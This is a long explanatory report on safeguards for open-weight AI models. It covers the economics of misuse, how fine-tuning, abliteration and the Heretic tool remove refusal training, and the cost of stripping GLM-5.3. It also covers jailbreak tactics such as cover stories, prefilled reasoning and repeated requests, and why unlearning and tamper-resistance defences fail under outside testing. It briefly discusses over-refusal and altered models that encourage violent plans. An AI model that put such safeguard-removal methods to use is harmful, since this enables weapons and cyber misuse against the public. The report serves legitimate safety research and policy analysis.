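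If misusers can move freely between models, the AI industry's overall protection is a weakest-link good, meaning that one capable model with poor safeguards sets the level for everybody. A new developer can lower that level but cannot raise it. The tools for defeating safeguards follow the best-shot rule, at least for misusers, who need only the best tool that anyone has made.

Hirshleifer's findings about incentives sound more encouraging. The weakest-link rule tends to reduce the shortfall in contributions that free riding causes, because people know that nobody else can make up for what they fail to contribute. The best-shot rule makes the shortfall worse. The experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this pattern. This would mean that developers have good reason to do their part, and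 that most misusers will wait for someone else to make the tool.

Neither tendency helps much here. Free riding by thousands of misusers makes little difference, since one toolmaker is enough. Weakest-link groups do well when their members want similar things, and Varian shows that if the members are identical, each one's private choice is also best for the group. But AI developers vary widely in how much they would lose from misuse and what safeguards cost them, and some small open-weight projects have no one left to maintain them.

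Varian's model also implies that careful developers will relax their safeguards until they match the careless ones, but this does not seem to have happened. Companies' safeguards still differ widely, which suggests that some companies have other reasons to invest in them, such as reputation or fear of lawsuits. One developer may also have the only model capable enough for a particular misuse, and then everyone's protection against that misuse depends on that developer's safeguards.

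The model also implies that making one party compensate the others for every failure, whether or not that party was careless, does not generally work for weakest links. A weakest-link system needs everyone's effort, and parties who expect full compensation have no reason to make any. Varian concludes that a court should set a standard of care and hold liable those who fall below it. For AI, this would favour a minimum standard for every capable model over heavy penalties for a few leading companies, although no such standard can improve weights that are already public.

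Varian then adds an attacker, whose cost is d per unit of effort and who gains w if the system fails. The outcome depends on which side has the lower ratio of cost to benefit. If c/v is lower than d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter further attacks. If d/w is lower, the defender has to put in as much effort as possible, and the attacker keeps attacking. A shared tool lowers d for everyone who has it without lowering c, so a whole group of people who would have given up may attack instead.

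### Why many people do not take the cheapest route

The cost model assumes that misusers know every option, can use all of them, and care only about the price. Few people are like that, so protection falls to the level of the weakest product more slowly than the model predicts.

Hardware keeps many people from running the most capable open-weight models. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* notes that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is far too large for a home computer, but describes this as a practical obstacle that would disappear if someone ran an altered copy as an online service. The operator would buy or rent the hardware, and customers would need only an account. In the cost model, thousands of customers would share a large expense that each would otherwise have to pay alone.

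*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws with AI, notes that users of open weights save the developer's fees but must still pay for computing power, engineering, maintenance and checking. A cheap model that reports many false flaws can cost more overall than an expensive one, because somebody has to check them all. A fair comparison of m between two models therefore has to assume results of the same quality.

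Legal risk deters some people much more than others. Biddle and colleagues expected copying to do less harm to companies that sold to other businesses, since most businesses try to obey the law and police their own networks. Similarly, a firm might avoid an altered AI model even if it would save the firm money. Someone already planning a serious crime has much less reason to worry about breaking a licence agreement.

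A more general objection to weakest-link reasoning is that it predicts far more harm than people suffer. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) notes that most internet users seem to get through each year unharmed, despite careless habits that criminals could exploit. Its explanation is that criminals who attack millions of people need to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million dogs costs more than the accounts would yield. This is a good reason to doubt that every weakness leads to mass fraud. It is less reassuring about AI, which could make that kind of research much cheaper, or about an attacker who has one target and does not care about profit.

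Ignorance and habit slow people down too. *Guardrails Under Test* accepts that terrorist groups adopt new technology slowly and have usually preferred tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get, but argues that an altered open-weight model on private hardware now fits that description rather well, with no account to ban and no company keeping logs. The steering locks also did more to stop casual offenders than determined ones. As more British cars had the locks, a growing share of stolen cars was never recovered, which Webb took as a sign that joyriding was giving way to professional theft and insurance fraud.

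## Why does refusal training fail once the weights are public?

Refusal training makes a model much less likely to answer dangerous questions but removes very little of its ability to answer them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the refusals and keep the model's abilities. Researchers showed this in 2023, when it still took some expertise. By 2026, a free program could do it to a small model in a few minutes.

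### A thin layer

A language model spends most of its training learning to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook requires some knowledge of chemistry, so the model learns it. Refusal training comes later and uses far less material. Developers reward the model for declining certain requests, and a small change to the weights is enough to earn the reward. The model becomes likely to begin some answers with an apology, but it keeps its knowledge of chemistry because the reward depends on the answer it gives, not on the answers it could have given.

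*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured willingness and ability separately. To test willingness, the researchers used one model to generate more than 1,100 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and another to judge whether the replies complied. To test ability, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions from the same fields, which models rarely refuse because the questions are harmless in themselves. A refusal could not hide the answer anyway, because the researchers checked which of the letters A, B, C and D the model rated most probable as the next word.

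They then multiplied the two results:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The "safety gap" is how much this score rises when the safeguards are removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model answers 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and complies with 5% of the harmful requests, for a score of 0.035. If someone removes the refusals, compliance might rise to 95% and accuracy slip to 69%, for a score of about 0.66. A small model with 40% accuracy and the same compliance rates would go from 0.02 to 0.38. The two models look almost equally safe with the refusals in place, even though the large one scores much higher once they are removed.

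Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with models ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. The gap widened as the models got bigger, because removing refusals exposes whatever ability a model has, and bigger models have more.

The score is a rough measure. Guessing on a four-option test gets a quarter of the answers right, which inflates weak models' scores, and choosing the right answer is much easier than helping a person through a failing experiment. The researchers used a proxy test partly because a collection of dangerous questions with expert answers would itself be a hazard. Still, the result suggests that an open-weight model's refusal rate is a poor guide to its risk. In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models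 for dangerous abilities with the refusals removed. OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss soon afterwards.

### Ten examples

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers adjust through its interface, on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers. This cost less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning had much the same effect on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

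Fine-tuning on ten examples can undo refusal training because the model has already learned the dangerous facts, and the examples only weaken its general tendency to refuse. This is also why examples about one kind of crime can bring back answers about another.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakened the refusals, though less. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a business could adapt an open-weight model for its own purposes, damage the refusals without noticing, and then publish the model or run it as a service, allowing others to misuse it.

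### One direction

As a model reads a request, each layer of its network turns the text into a list of thousands of numbers, the model's internal activity at that layer. These numbers give a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in that space have a meaning, so moving the position along one of them changes, for example, the language or tone of the answer.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) compared the internal activity of 13 open-weight chat models on harmful and harmless requests. In every model, they found a single direction in that activity that largely controlled whether the model refused. When they erased this direction, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. The second result helps rule out the possibility that the direction merely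 accompanies refusal without causing it.

A model's representation of requests can be pictured as a two-dimensional map, where north–south position stands for a request's subject and east–west position for how strongly it triggers a refusal. A question about bread and a question about bombs are far apart in both dimensions. If someone gives every point the same east–west position, the model can still tell the two questions apart by subject, but neither triggers a refusal. A real model has thousands of dimensions and loses very little when one is removed.

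Abliteration builds this change into the weights permanently, with no further training. Dombrowski and colleagues found that it took less computing than fine-tuning and did less damage to the model's answers to ordinary questions.

It is less certain why refusals gather in one place. A plausible reason is that a model has to decline requests about bombs, fraud and computer viruses in much the same way, and a single shared signal is an efficient way to do that. Developers can try to train refusals to be harder to remove, and this has had some success against particular attacks, but anyone who has the weights can keep trying new attacks in private.

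### From a paper to a program

In 2025 the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free tool that automates abliteration, so its users do not need to understand what a direction is. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that they type two lines of instructions and that the process can take just a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this once took a senior data scientist at a leading lab, and that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can now do it. Johansen's interface did something similar for DVDs by opening DeCSS to people who could not program.

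Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to NPR. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found more than 6,500 on the site in July 2026 labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". The July count covers more labels, so comparing it with the May count doesn't give a growth rate. Uploaders also choose the labels themselves and often post one model in several file formats. There are certainly far fewer than 6,500 distinct models, and many of them are small and not very capable. The count is better evidence of how easy it has become to alter models this way than of how many capable altered models exist.

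Some people sell models with the refusals removed. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) describes a start-up called Abliteration, which on 31 August 2026 announced such a model based on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released that same month.

### What it cost to strip GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is a much harder case than the small models people alter on laptops. Its weights fill 141 files, and it needs data-centre hardware. It is also good enough at building cyberattacks that Anthropic, the developer of the closed Claude models, studied it in detail. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests.

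*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures for removing a model's refusals. The work took about 2,200 GPU-hours, which cost roughly $4,400 at about two dollars an hour. Anthropic estimated that a practiced team would need closer to 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. The model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before the change and between 2% and 12% afterwards. Its results on science questions did not drop.

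The science questions checked whether the altered model had lost ability, since a model that agrees to everything and gets everything wrong would be no use to an attacker. They are a fair test of knowledge but a weaker test of whether the model can still carry out long jobs with many steps, where small errors add up. According to Stokel-Walker, one of the people who posted an altered GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face claims that it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, which falls inside Anthropic's range.

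The 64% and 100% come from a separate experiment, in which Anthropic tried three approaches 50 times each in a simulated world:

| Approach | How often GLM-5.3 complied | The same approach against Claude |
|---|---|---|
| A cover story about an authorised security exercise | 64% | Claude refused |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it | 92% | Anthropic's interface does not allow this |
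| Abliteration | 100% | Outsiders do not have the weights |

Compliance in all 50 trials is consistent with the few refusals that remained in the other test. If the trials were independent, a model that refused 6% of the time would comply in all 50 about one time in 22.

The second approach works because a model writes one word at a time, based on the words before it. Refusal training mostly affects how an answer begins, so once the opening is cooperative, a refusal is less likely to follow.

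Fasano and colleagues correctly write that these attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models, but the table shows two different reasons. Claude resisted the cover story, which suggests that better training, perhaps with other safeguards behind it, could have lowered GLM-5.3's 64%. The other two approaches could not be used on Claude, so we can't tell from them how well its refusals would hold up. Nobody outside Anthropic can find out what it would cost to abliterate Claude, and there is no good reason to think it would cost much more.

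Vonk points out that Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Z.ai says it held the weights back for two weeks after launching the model on 14 August, to finish its safety evaluation and strengthen the model's defences. Fasano and colleagues say the model came out "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk thinks both accounts can be right, and the figures support that. The model refused nine harmful requests in ten, so it had some safety training, but removing that training cost about as much as a used car.

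### Refusals that hardly got in the way

People often don't need to edit a model to get past its refusals. When AISI tested the hacking skills of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 (the predecessor of GLM-5.3) and DeepSeek V4-Pro, safeguards barely impeded the work. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program does without seeing its source code. It complied after the testers repeated the task a few times.

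Repeating a refused request can work because a model picks its words partly at random. Suppose it refuses a certain request 70% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it refuses five times in a row is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17%, so a user who asks five times has about an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. The operator of a closed service could suspend that user's account.

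This evidence covers only cyber tasks, and much of what AISI asked for resembles routine network defense work. Z.ai and DeepSeek may never have meant their models to refuse such requests. The evidence doesn't show that the same models would comply as readily with requests about biological weapons.

### The case for removing refusals

Refusal training also produces over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one. A crime novelist asking about poisons or a nurse asking about overdoses may run into this. It is a constant nuisance for people who test computer security, because they have to write attack code to find out whether an attack would work. The start-up Abliteration sells its model for this kind of work, and 商傳媒 reports that the company is apparently targeting developers who are tired of the caution of models such as Anthropic's Fable 5.

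Altered models have other legitimate uses. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, told NPR that police may use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Safety researchers need these models too. Dombrowski and colleagues had to remove safeguards to measure the gap between a model with them and one without them.

Weidmann objects to the refusals themselves, which he calls censorship. He compares a model to a search engine and says that Heretic merely turns it into "an answering machine". He accepts that criminals will use unrestricted models, as they use other tools, but it bothers him more that a handful of companies decide what everyone else may ask. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay powerful permanently.

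The comparison with a search engine is reasonable for factual questions, but weaker for a model that writes working attack software or helps a person through weeks of work on a failing project. Hunter had also seen some abliterated models respond to violent plans with cheerful encouragement, which a list of search results doesn't offer. He worried about what that might do to someone with no other company. Weidmann's point about power is harder to dismiss, since the large developers have versions of their models without the safeguards and choose who else gets them.

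The harm from altered models is hard to estimate because they run where nobody can observe them. NPR found only scattered signs of it. Someone in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a crime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a user who wanted help with scam calls.

Critics mostly accept that the tools have good uses but object to how freely the altered models circulate. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, grants in Stokel-Walker's article that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering finished models to everybody without restriction. Removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 would have cost a criminal several thousand dollars and taken some expertise, whereas altered copies were online within days of its release.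 For small models, Heretic has already nearly eliminated this difference, since making an altered copy is almost as easy as downloading one.

Selling access to an altered model raises a slightly different problem. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found it alarming that a US company could sell dangerous capabilities with no regulation. But a company that runs an altered model on its own servers can put some restrictions back. Abliteration says that its models will not produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm, and it could in principle check who its customers are. Neither is possible with a model file posted on Hugging Face, although the site can take the file down, as it did with one altered GLM-5.3 in October.

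Security testers and researchers would probably lose little if they had to apply for access to unrestricted models. Weidmann would still object, because someone would have to decide who gets access. The two sides disagree less about the risks than about whether anyone deserves that authority. Arditi, whose work made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn".

### The six tests

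The user runs the model that does the refusing, and so has full control over enforcement. People without technical skill can remove the refusals with Heretic or download a copy that someone else has altered. Z.ai cannot repair copies already in circulation. It can train its next model to refuse more robustly, but altered copies of GLM-5.3 will keep working. Their owners can ask as many questions as they like, so the copies are useful even for a project that needs hundreds of answers.

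All 13 models that Arditi and colleagues examined had a refusal direction in their activity, and a program can search for it afresh in each model. One tool can therefore exploit the same weakness across the industry, even though the models share no secret like the HDCP master key and one model's refusal direction is of no use in another. A developer with an unusual design might gain some time while somebody adapts the tool.

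The developer of a capable open-weight model cannot count on misusers lacking a substitute when the model refuses them, because a copy altered to remove the refusals has practically the same abilities as the original.

The cost model used Anthropic's figure for GLM-5.3, $4,400, as F. People who download an altered copy pay only m, which is considerable for a model this large because most of them would have to rent the hardware. But people who use the original GLM-5.3 for honest work pay the same rent. The refusals add no cost, so abliteration has nullified them for anyone willing to look for an altered copy.

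Refusal training still works on people who don't look for a way around it, and a company that offers the unaltered GLM-5.3 to its customers gets a chatbot that turns down most plainly harmful requests.

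## Can dangerous knowledge be removed so that fine-tuning does not restore it?

Removing a model's refusals helps a misuser only if the model contains knowledge that is useful for causing harm. Some developers therefore target the knowledge itself. They can train it out of a finished model, add training that makes it hard to put back, or prevent the model from learning it in the first place. Prevention has worked much better in tests than the other two approaches, but it suits narrow facts better than general skills.

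### Unlearning a finished model

In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues published a test of dangerous knowledge together with a method for removing it. The test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), consists of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. Experts wrote the questions to be harmless in themselves but close to dangerous material, so a model that does badly on them probably doesn't know the dangerous material either. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that the questions and the accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce.

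The removal method is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It fine-tunes the model so that dangerous text sets off meaningless activity inside the network, while all other text sets off the same activity as before. In simplified form, training tries to make this quantity small:

distance(activity on dangerous text, random numbers) + α × distance(activity on other text, original activity)

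The developer uses the number α to set how much weight the training gives to preserving the model's other abilities. If the training works, later layers of the network receive noise whenever the dangerous subject comes up, and the model's answers about it are no better than guesses.

Fine-tuning can quickly restore knowledge that RMU appeared to remove. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested RMU on medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in they used because small models know too little about weapons to measure. They fine-tuned each altered model on medical articles until it could predict new ones as well as an unaltered model could. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed one-thirteenth as many tokens (words or parts of words) to reach that level as a model trained without seeing the medical words, even though the RMU model started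 out much worse at medicine. Its errors fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the other model improved gradually.

### Suppressed or absent

Such a sudden recovery suggests that the RMU model was regaining access to medical knowledge it already had. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly describes safety fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that helped run the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, concludes in a blog post of the same name that suppressing knowledge after training is a plausible safeguard only if users must go through an interface the developer monitors.

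A relearning test can check whether unlearning removed knowledge from a model or only suppressed it. Suppose a model answered questions about 1,000 separate facts correctly before unlearning and gets them all wrong afterward. A tester trains it on 500 of the facts and then asks about the other 500. If the second set can't be worked out from the first, the new training can't have taught it, so any of those facts the model now gets right must have been in its weights all along.

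A harsher version of the test trains the model on unrelated text, as O'Brien and colleagues did with ordinary Wikipedia articles. One model they tested had been through circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that diverts the network's activity on harmful text away from its usual pattern. This model quickly regained its knowledge of biological threats, although the articles contained nothing about them. Models never trained on text about biological threats did not improve on the subject.

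The relearning test is less reliable for skills than for isolated facts. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn patterns in proteins much as language models learn patterns in text. They trained one model without any proteins from viruses, then fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of other proteins. This closed 63% of the original gap between it and an unfiltered model in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The fine-tuning did not restore hidden knowledge of viral proteins, because the model had none. It made the model better at judging mutations in general, and some of that improvement carried over to viral proteins.

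### Training against a future attacker

If a little fine-tuning can undo unlearning, a developer might try to make the fine-tuning fail. Three well-known methods are designed to do this in different ways.

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) rehearses the attack. During training, the developer repeatedly takes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples as an attacker would, and measures how harmful it has become. The developer then adjusts the original so that the same attack would have worked less well. TAR tries to make this sum small:

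average harmfulness after the simulated attacks + λ × damage to ordinary abilities

As with α in RMU, the developer chooses λ to balance the two aims.

Without any rehearsal, RepNoise pushes the network's activity on harmful text towards random noise, much as RMU does, to leave an attacker's fine-tuning little useful structure to build on.

SEAM sets a trap. Fine-tuning works by calculating which small change to every weight would most reduce the model's errors on the current examples. This set of changes is a direction in which to move the weights, called a gradient. SEAM compares the gradient for harmful answers with the gradient for ordinary tasks:

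cosine similarity(harmful gradient, ordinary gradient)

The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. SEAM trains the model towards −1, so that each step an attacker takes towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. The attacker should end up with a model that no longer refuses harmful requests but can't answer them competently.

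Researchers have used methods like these to protect both refusals and knowledge removal. The outside tests described next mostly measured whether a model would answer harmful requests, so they are more direct evidence about refusals than about knowledge removal.

### What later testers changed

TAR and RepNoise did well in their developers' own tests. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xiangyu Qi and colleagues repeated those tests with ordinary variations. Changes to the random starting point, the training software, the pace of training, the format of the prompts or the examples were enough to overturn the original conclusions. None of these changes requires cunning, and an attacker could make several by accident.

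Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, varied attacks in this way systematically. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, and tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of attack and model. Another AI model scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly they complied. The researchers kept the most harmful result for each pairing, but only if the model had lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test. Without that limit, an attack can count as successful even if it badly damages the model's general abilities. One model's general score fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers aimed only for harmfulness.

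All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attacks. A version of Meta's Llama 3 defended with TAR did somewhat better than the undefended original, with a worst score 0.12 lower. But the defence had lowered its general score even before any attack, to about 18% against 45% for the original. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues also themselves applied TAR and six other defences to three models. TAR lowered the average harmfulness under attack from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

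The same defence could work well or fail depending on the attack. Booster penalises the progress an attacker would make in one simulated step, which is one adjustment of the weights based on a small batch of examples. It cut one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attack lasted at most 64 steps and only 2% of the examples were harmful. Against a full-strength attack, neither Booster nor a version of TAR kept any of the three models below 0.82, even after the researchers tuned the defences.

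Zloczower and colleagues tested the effect of longer training. They applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps. They did this at three training speeds, and all 72 runs left the model more harmful than it was at the start. On Llama 3.1 at the highest speed, the defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished with 0.528.

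The defence VAA did hold on one model, Zephyr, whose harmfulness never rose above 0.069. But VAA had already reduced Zephyr's general score from 0.664 to 0.425, and it might still have failed if the attack had run longer than 3,375 steps. Although TAR, RepNoise and SEAM were not among the six defences, Zloczower and colleagues argue that they share the same weakness, because each prepares for a limited attacker, such as one who trains for only a few steps or leaves the weights close to where they started. Nothing keeps the protection in place once the attacker has moved the weights further than the developer planned for.

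The attacker's training budget decides the result because the developer must commit to a defence before release, and the attacker then chooses how long to train. Extra training is also cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a 10,000-step attack on a model with 6.9 billion parameters costs about $50 in computing. At that rate, a defence that forces an attacker to train for 1,000 steps instead of 100 adds about $4.50 to the attacker's costs.

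Attackers may not need to train the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried abliteration on versions of Llama 3.1 that they had defended with SEAM and TAR. On one set of harmful requests, it raised the share that the SEAM model answered from 2% to 73%. SEAM's trap depends on the attacker following the harmful gradient, and abliteration doesn't use gradients. The TAR model's share rose less, from 5% to 26%. These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack worked, which makes the attack look more effective. With a single variant chosen in advance, the SEAM model still answered 58% of the requests, but the TAR model answered only 6%.

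Kuo and colleagues then added simulated abliteration to the defensive training, which lowered the success of these attacks by 10% to 20%. Like the other defences, this prepares the model for an attack the developer anticipated, but the knowledge is still in the weights and a different attack could recover it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues used a more laborious method, training language models from scratch on filtered text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. To build the filter, they had an AI model list terms from papers related to biological threats, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of those terms. Their strictest version removed all of these documents, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to check the flagged documents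 and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

A model can beat chance on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge was as good as the unfiltered model's.

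O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models learned something, but their scores stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Developers of other defences have often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but Hossain and colleagues note that when outsiders tested such defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

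A model trained without texts on a subject can still learn it later, just as every model learns in its original training. Stephen Casper, who helped lead the work, therefore went too far when he said in an announcement from the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". In the paper, O'Brien and colleagues are more careful. They say that 10,000 training steps is not very much, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run several thousand. But the attacker also has to supply the missing knowledge, which they expect to be harder than running the training. Based on the cost of WMDP, they think a good set of training texts could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help.

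Filtering whole documents also wastes useful text, because a long, otherwise harmless article can contain a few dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, training a small classifier to mark medical words and phrases and then hiding these from the model. Their largest model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. For whole-document filtering, the factor was only about 30. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

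Rathi and Radford found that token removal helped a model learn to refuse questions about the removed subject, even though the model knew less about it. After training to decline medical questions, their filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it still answered ordinary questions. This may be because a model can easily tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones.

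### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Any filter makes mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when one of O'Brien and colleagues' classifiers was set to catch 98% of hazardous biology texts, more than half of the texts it flagged were harmless. A looser filter removes less harmless text but lets more dangerous text through.

Shilov and colleagues proposed letting the model read the dangerous text while controlling where the network stores what it learns. Their method reserves a small part of each layer for the dangerous subject. When the model reads a text labelled dangerous, training can change only the weights in the reserved part. When it reads a text labelled safe, training switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. When a text has no clear label, training can change the whole network as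 usual. At the end, the developer sets every weight in the reserved part to zero.

The method, called Selective Gradient Masking, handles unlabelled dangerous texts better than filtering does. Once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise, unlabelled texts on the same subject mostly change the weights there too, so deleting that part removes much of what the model learned from them. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, the researchers tried to remove Spanish but deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. A model trained on filtered data quickly learned Spanish from the stories the filter missed, while masking kept more of the language out.

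When Maiwald and colleagues used the method to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the extra control slowed general learning by about 6%. They also point out that one training run can produce two models. A developer could give trusted biologists the version with the reserved part and publish the version without it.

### How long a filter holds

Experiments disagree enormously about how much fine-tuning it takes to undo a filter.

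| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | What counted as recovery | Tokens needed after RMU | Tokens needed after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Predicting biology articles as well as an unfiltered model | 13 million | 85 to 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Predicting medical articles as well as an unfiltered model | 0.15 million (RMU added to a filtered model) | 0.10 million |
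| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Answering questions on biological threats as well as an unfiltered model | Not tested | More than 300 million |

The very small numbers in the middle row come from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026). Much of the gap between that result and O'Brien and colleagues' probably comes from the choice of measure. A model gets better at predicting medical articles as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style, but it can't answer a question about a particular virus without knowing the relevant fact. A claim that a safeguard withstood a given number of fine-tuning tokens therefore means little without the test used to decide when it had failed.

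To strengthen filtering, Glarou and Jaggi followed every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered text with one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it might be larger in a full-sized one. However, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 2 million tokens takes less than a minute on a single data-centre chip.

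Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins, which made the models worse at tasks involving viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. The computing cost rose with model size and was between $47 and $79 for the largest model. This estimate excludes the cost of finding the data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases.

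Maiwald and colleagues also say that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100. This estimate assumes that 10,000 steps would restore all the filtered knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues found that their models were still well short of that after 10,000 steps. Nobody has reported how many more steps an attacker would need. But an attacker who had the right texts could do even ten runs of that length for about $500, so the protection depends mainly on how hard the texts are to get.

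### Facts in the prompt, and skills

A person can also give a filtered model the missing knowledge without training it, by pasting a document into the prompt or letting the model search the web. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the summaries. The filtered models did well when given the summaries. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such text, so the researchers combined it with filtering. The combination failed when they both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

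O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is fair when a person needs one plain fact, but weaker for a novice who can't follow a technical paper, because a model that explains it and answers questions may provide the help they lack. The novice still has to know which papers to look for, which a model that already had the knowledge could have identified.

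Filtering works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works much less well for general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abusive text, and other researchers have found that filtering out toxic text sometimes makes a model easier to attack. Skills with both good and bad uses are probably even harder to remove. Experiments so far have tested filtering on biology, medicine, a language and viral proteins. Writing attack software takes the same programming languages, knowledge of networks and debugging as writing other software, so filtering out everything that teaches those skills would produce a model that few programmers would want. Filtering is therefore a poor way to address the cyberattack skills in GLM-5.3 that worried Anthropic.

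Even removing facts tends to make a model worse at related subjects. All the methods that Glarou and Jaggi compared made their models worse at biology as well as medicine, though the loss in biology was usually much smaller. A developer can accept such side effects more easily when removing a narrow topic in virology than when removing a subject that many customers use.

It is also unclear how well these results apply to leading models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when their unfiltered model could answer half of the WMDP biology questions, and it was weaker than other open models of its size. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the general biology left in its training data.

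Finally, developers have to filter the data before training. If they later decide they should have removed something else, they must train a new model from scratch, and the old weights will stay in circulation.

### Knowledge removal and the six tests

RMU and TAR leave dangerous knowledge in an open-weight model, so a user can recover it by fine-tuning. A model trained on filtered data does not contain that knowledge, and the user has to get it from another source.

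Models filtered to exclude the same subject could share a weakness even if they have no secret in common, because fine-tuning on a good collection of texts about that subject would restore the knowledge in all of them. If somebody posted such a collection, anyone could skip the most expensive part of the attack, whichever developer's model they wanted to alter.

Anyone who restores the knowledge can publish the finished model, so people with no skill could use it too. It is less clear who would do this than who would remove a model's refusals, since few hobbyists want detailed knowledge of biological threats. But scientists may have honest reasons to restore some of it. A virologist might want a protein model that works well on viruses, and might share it with colleagues.

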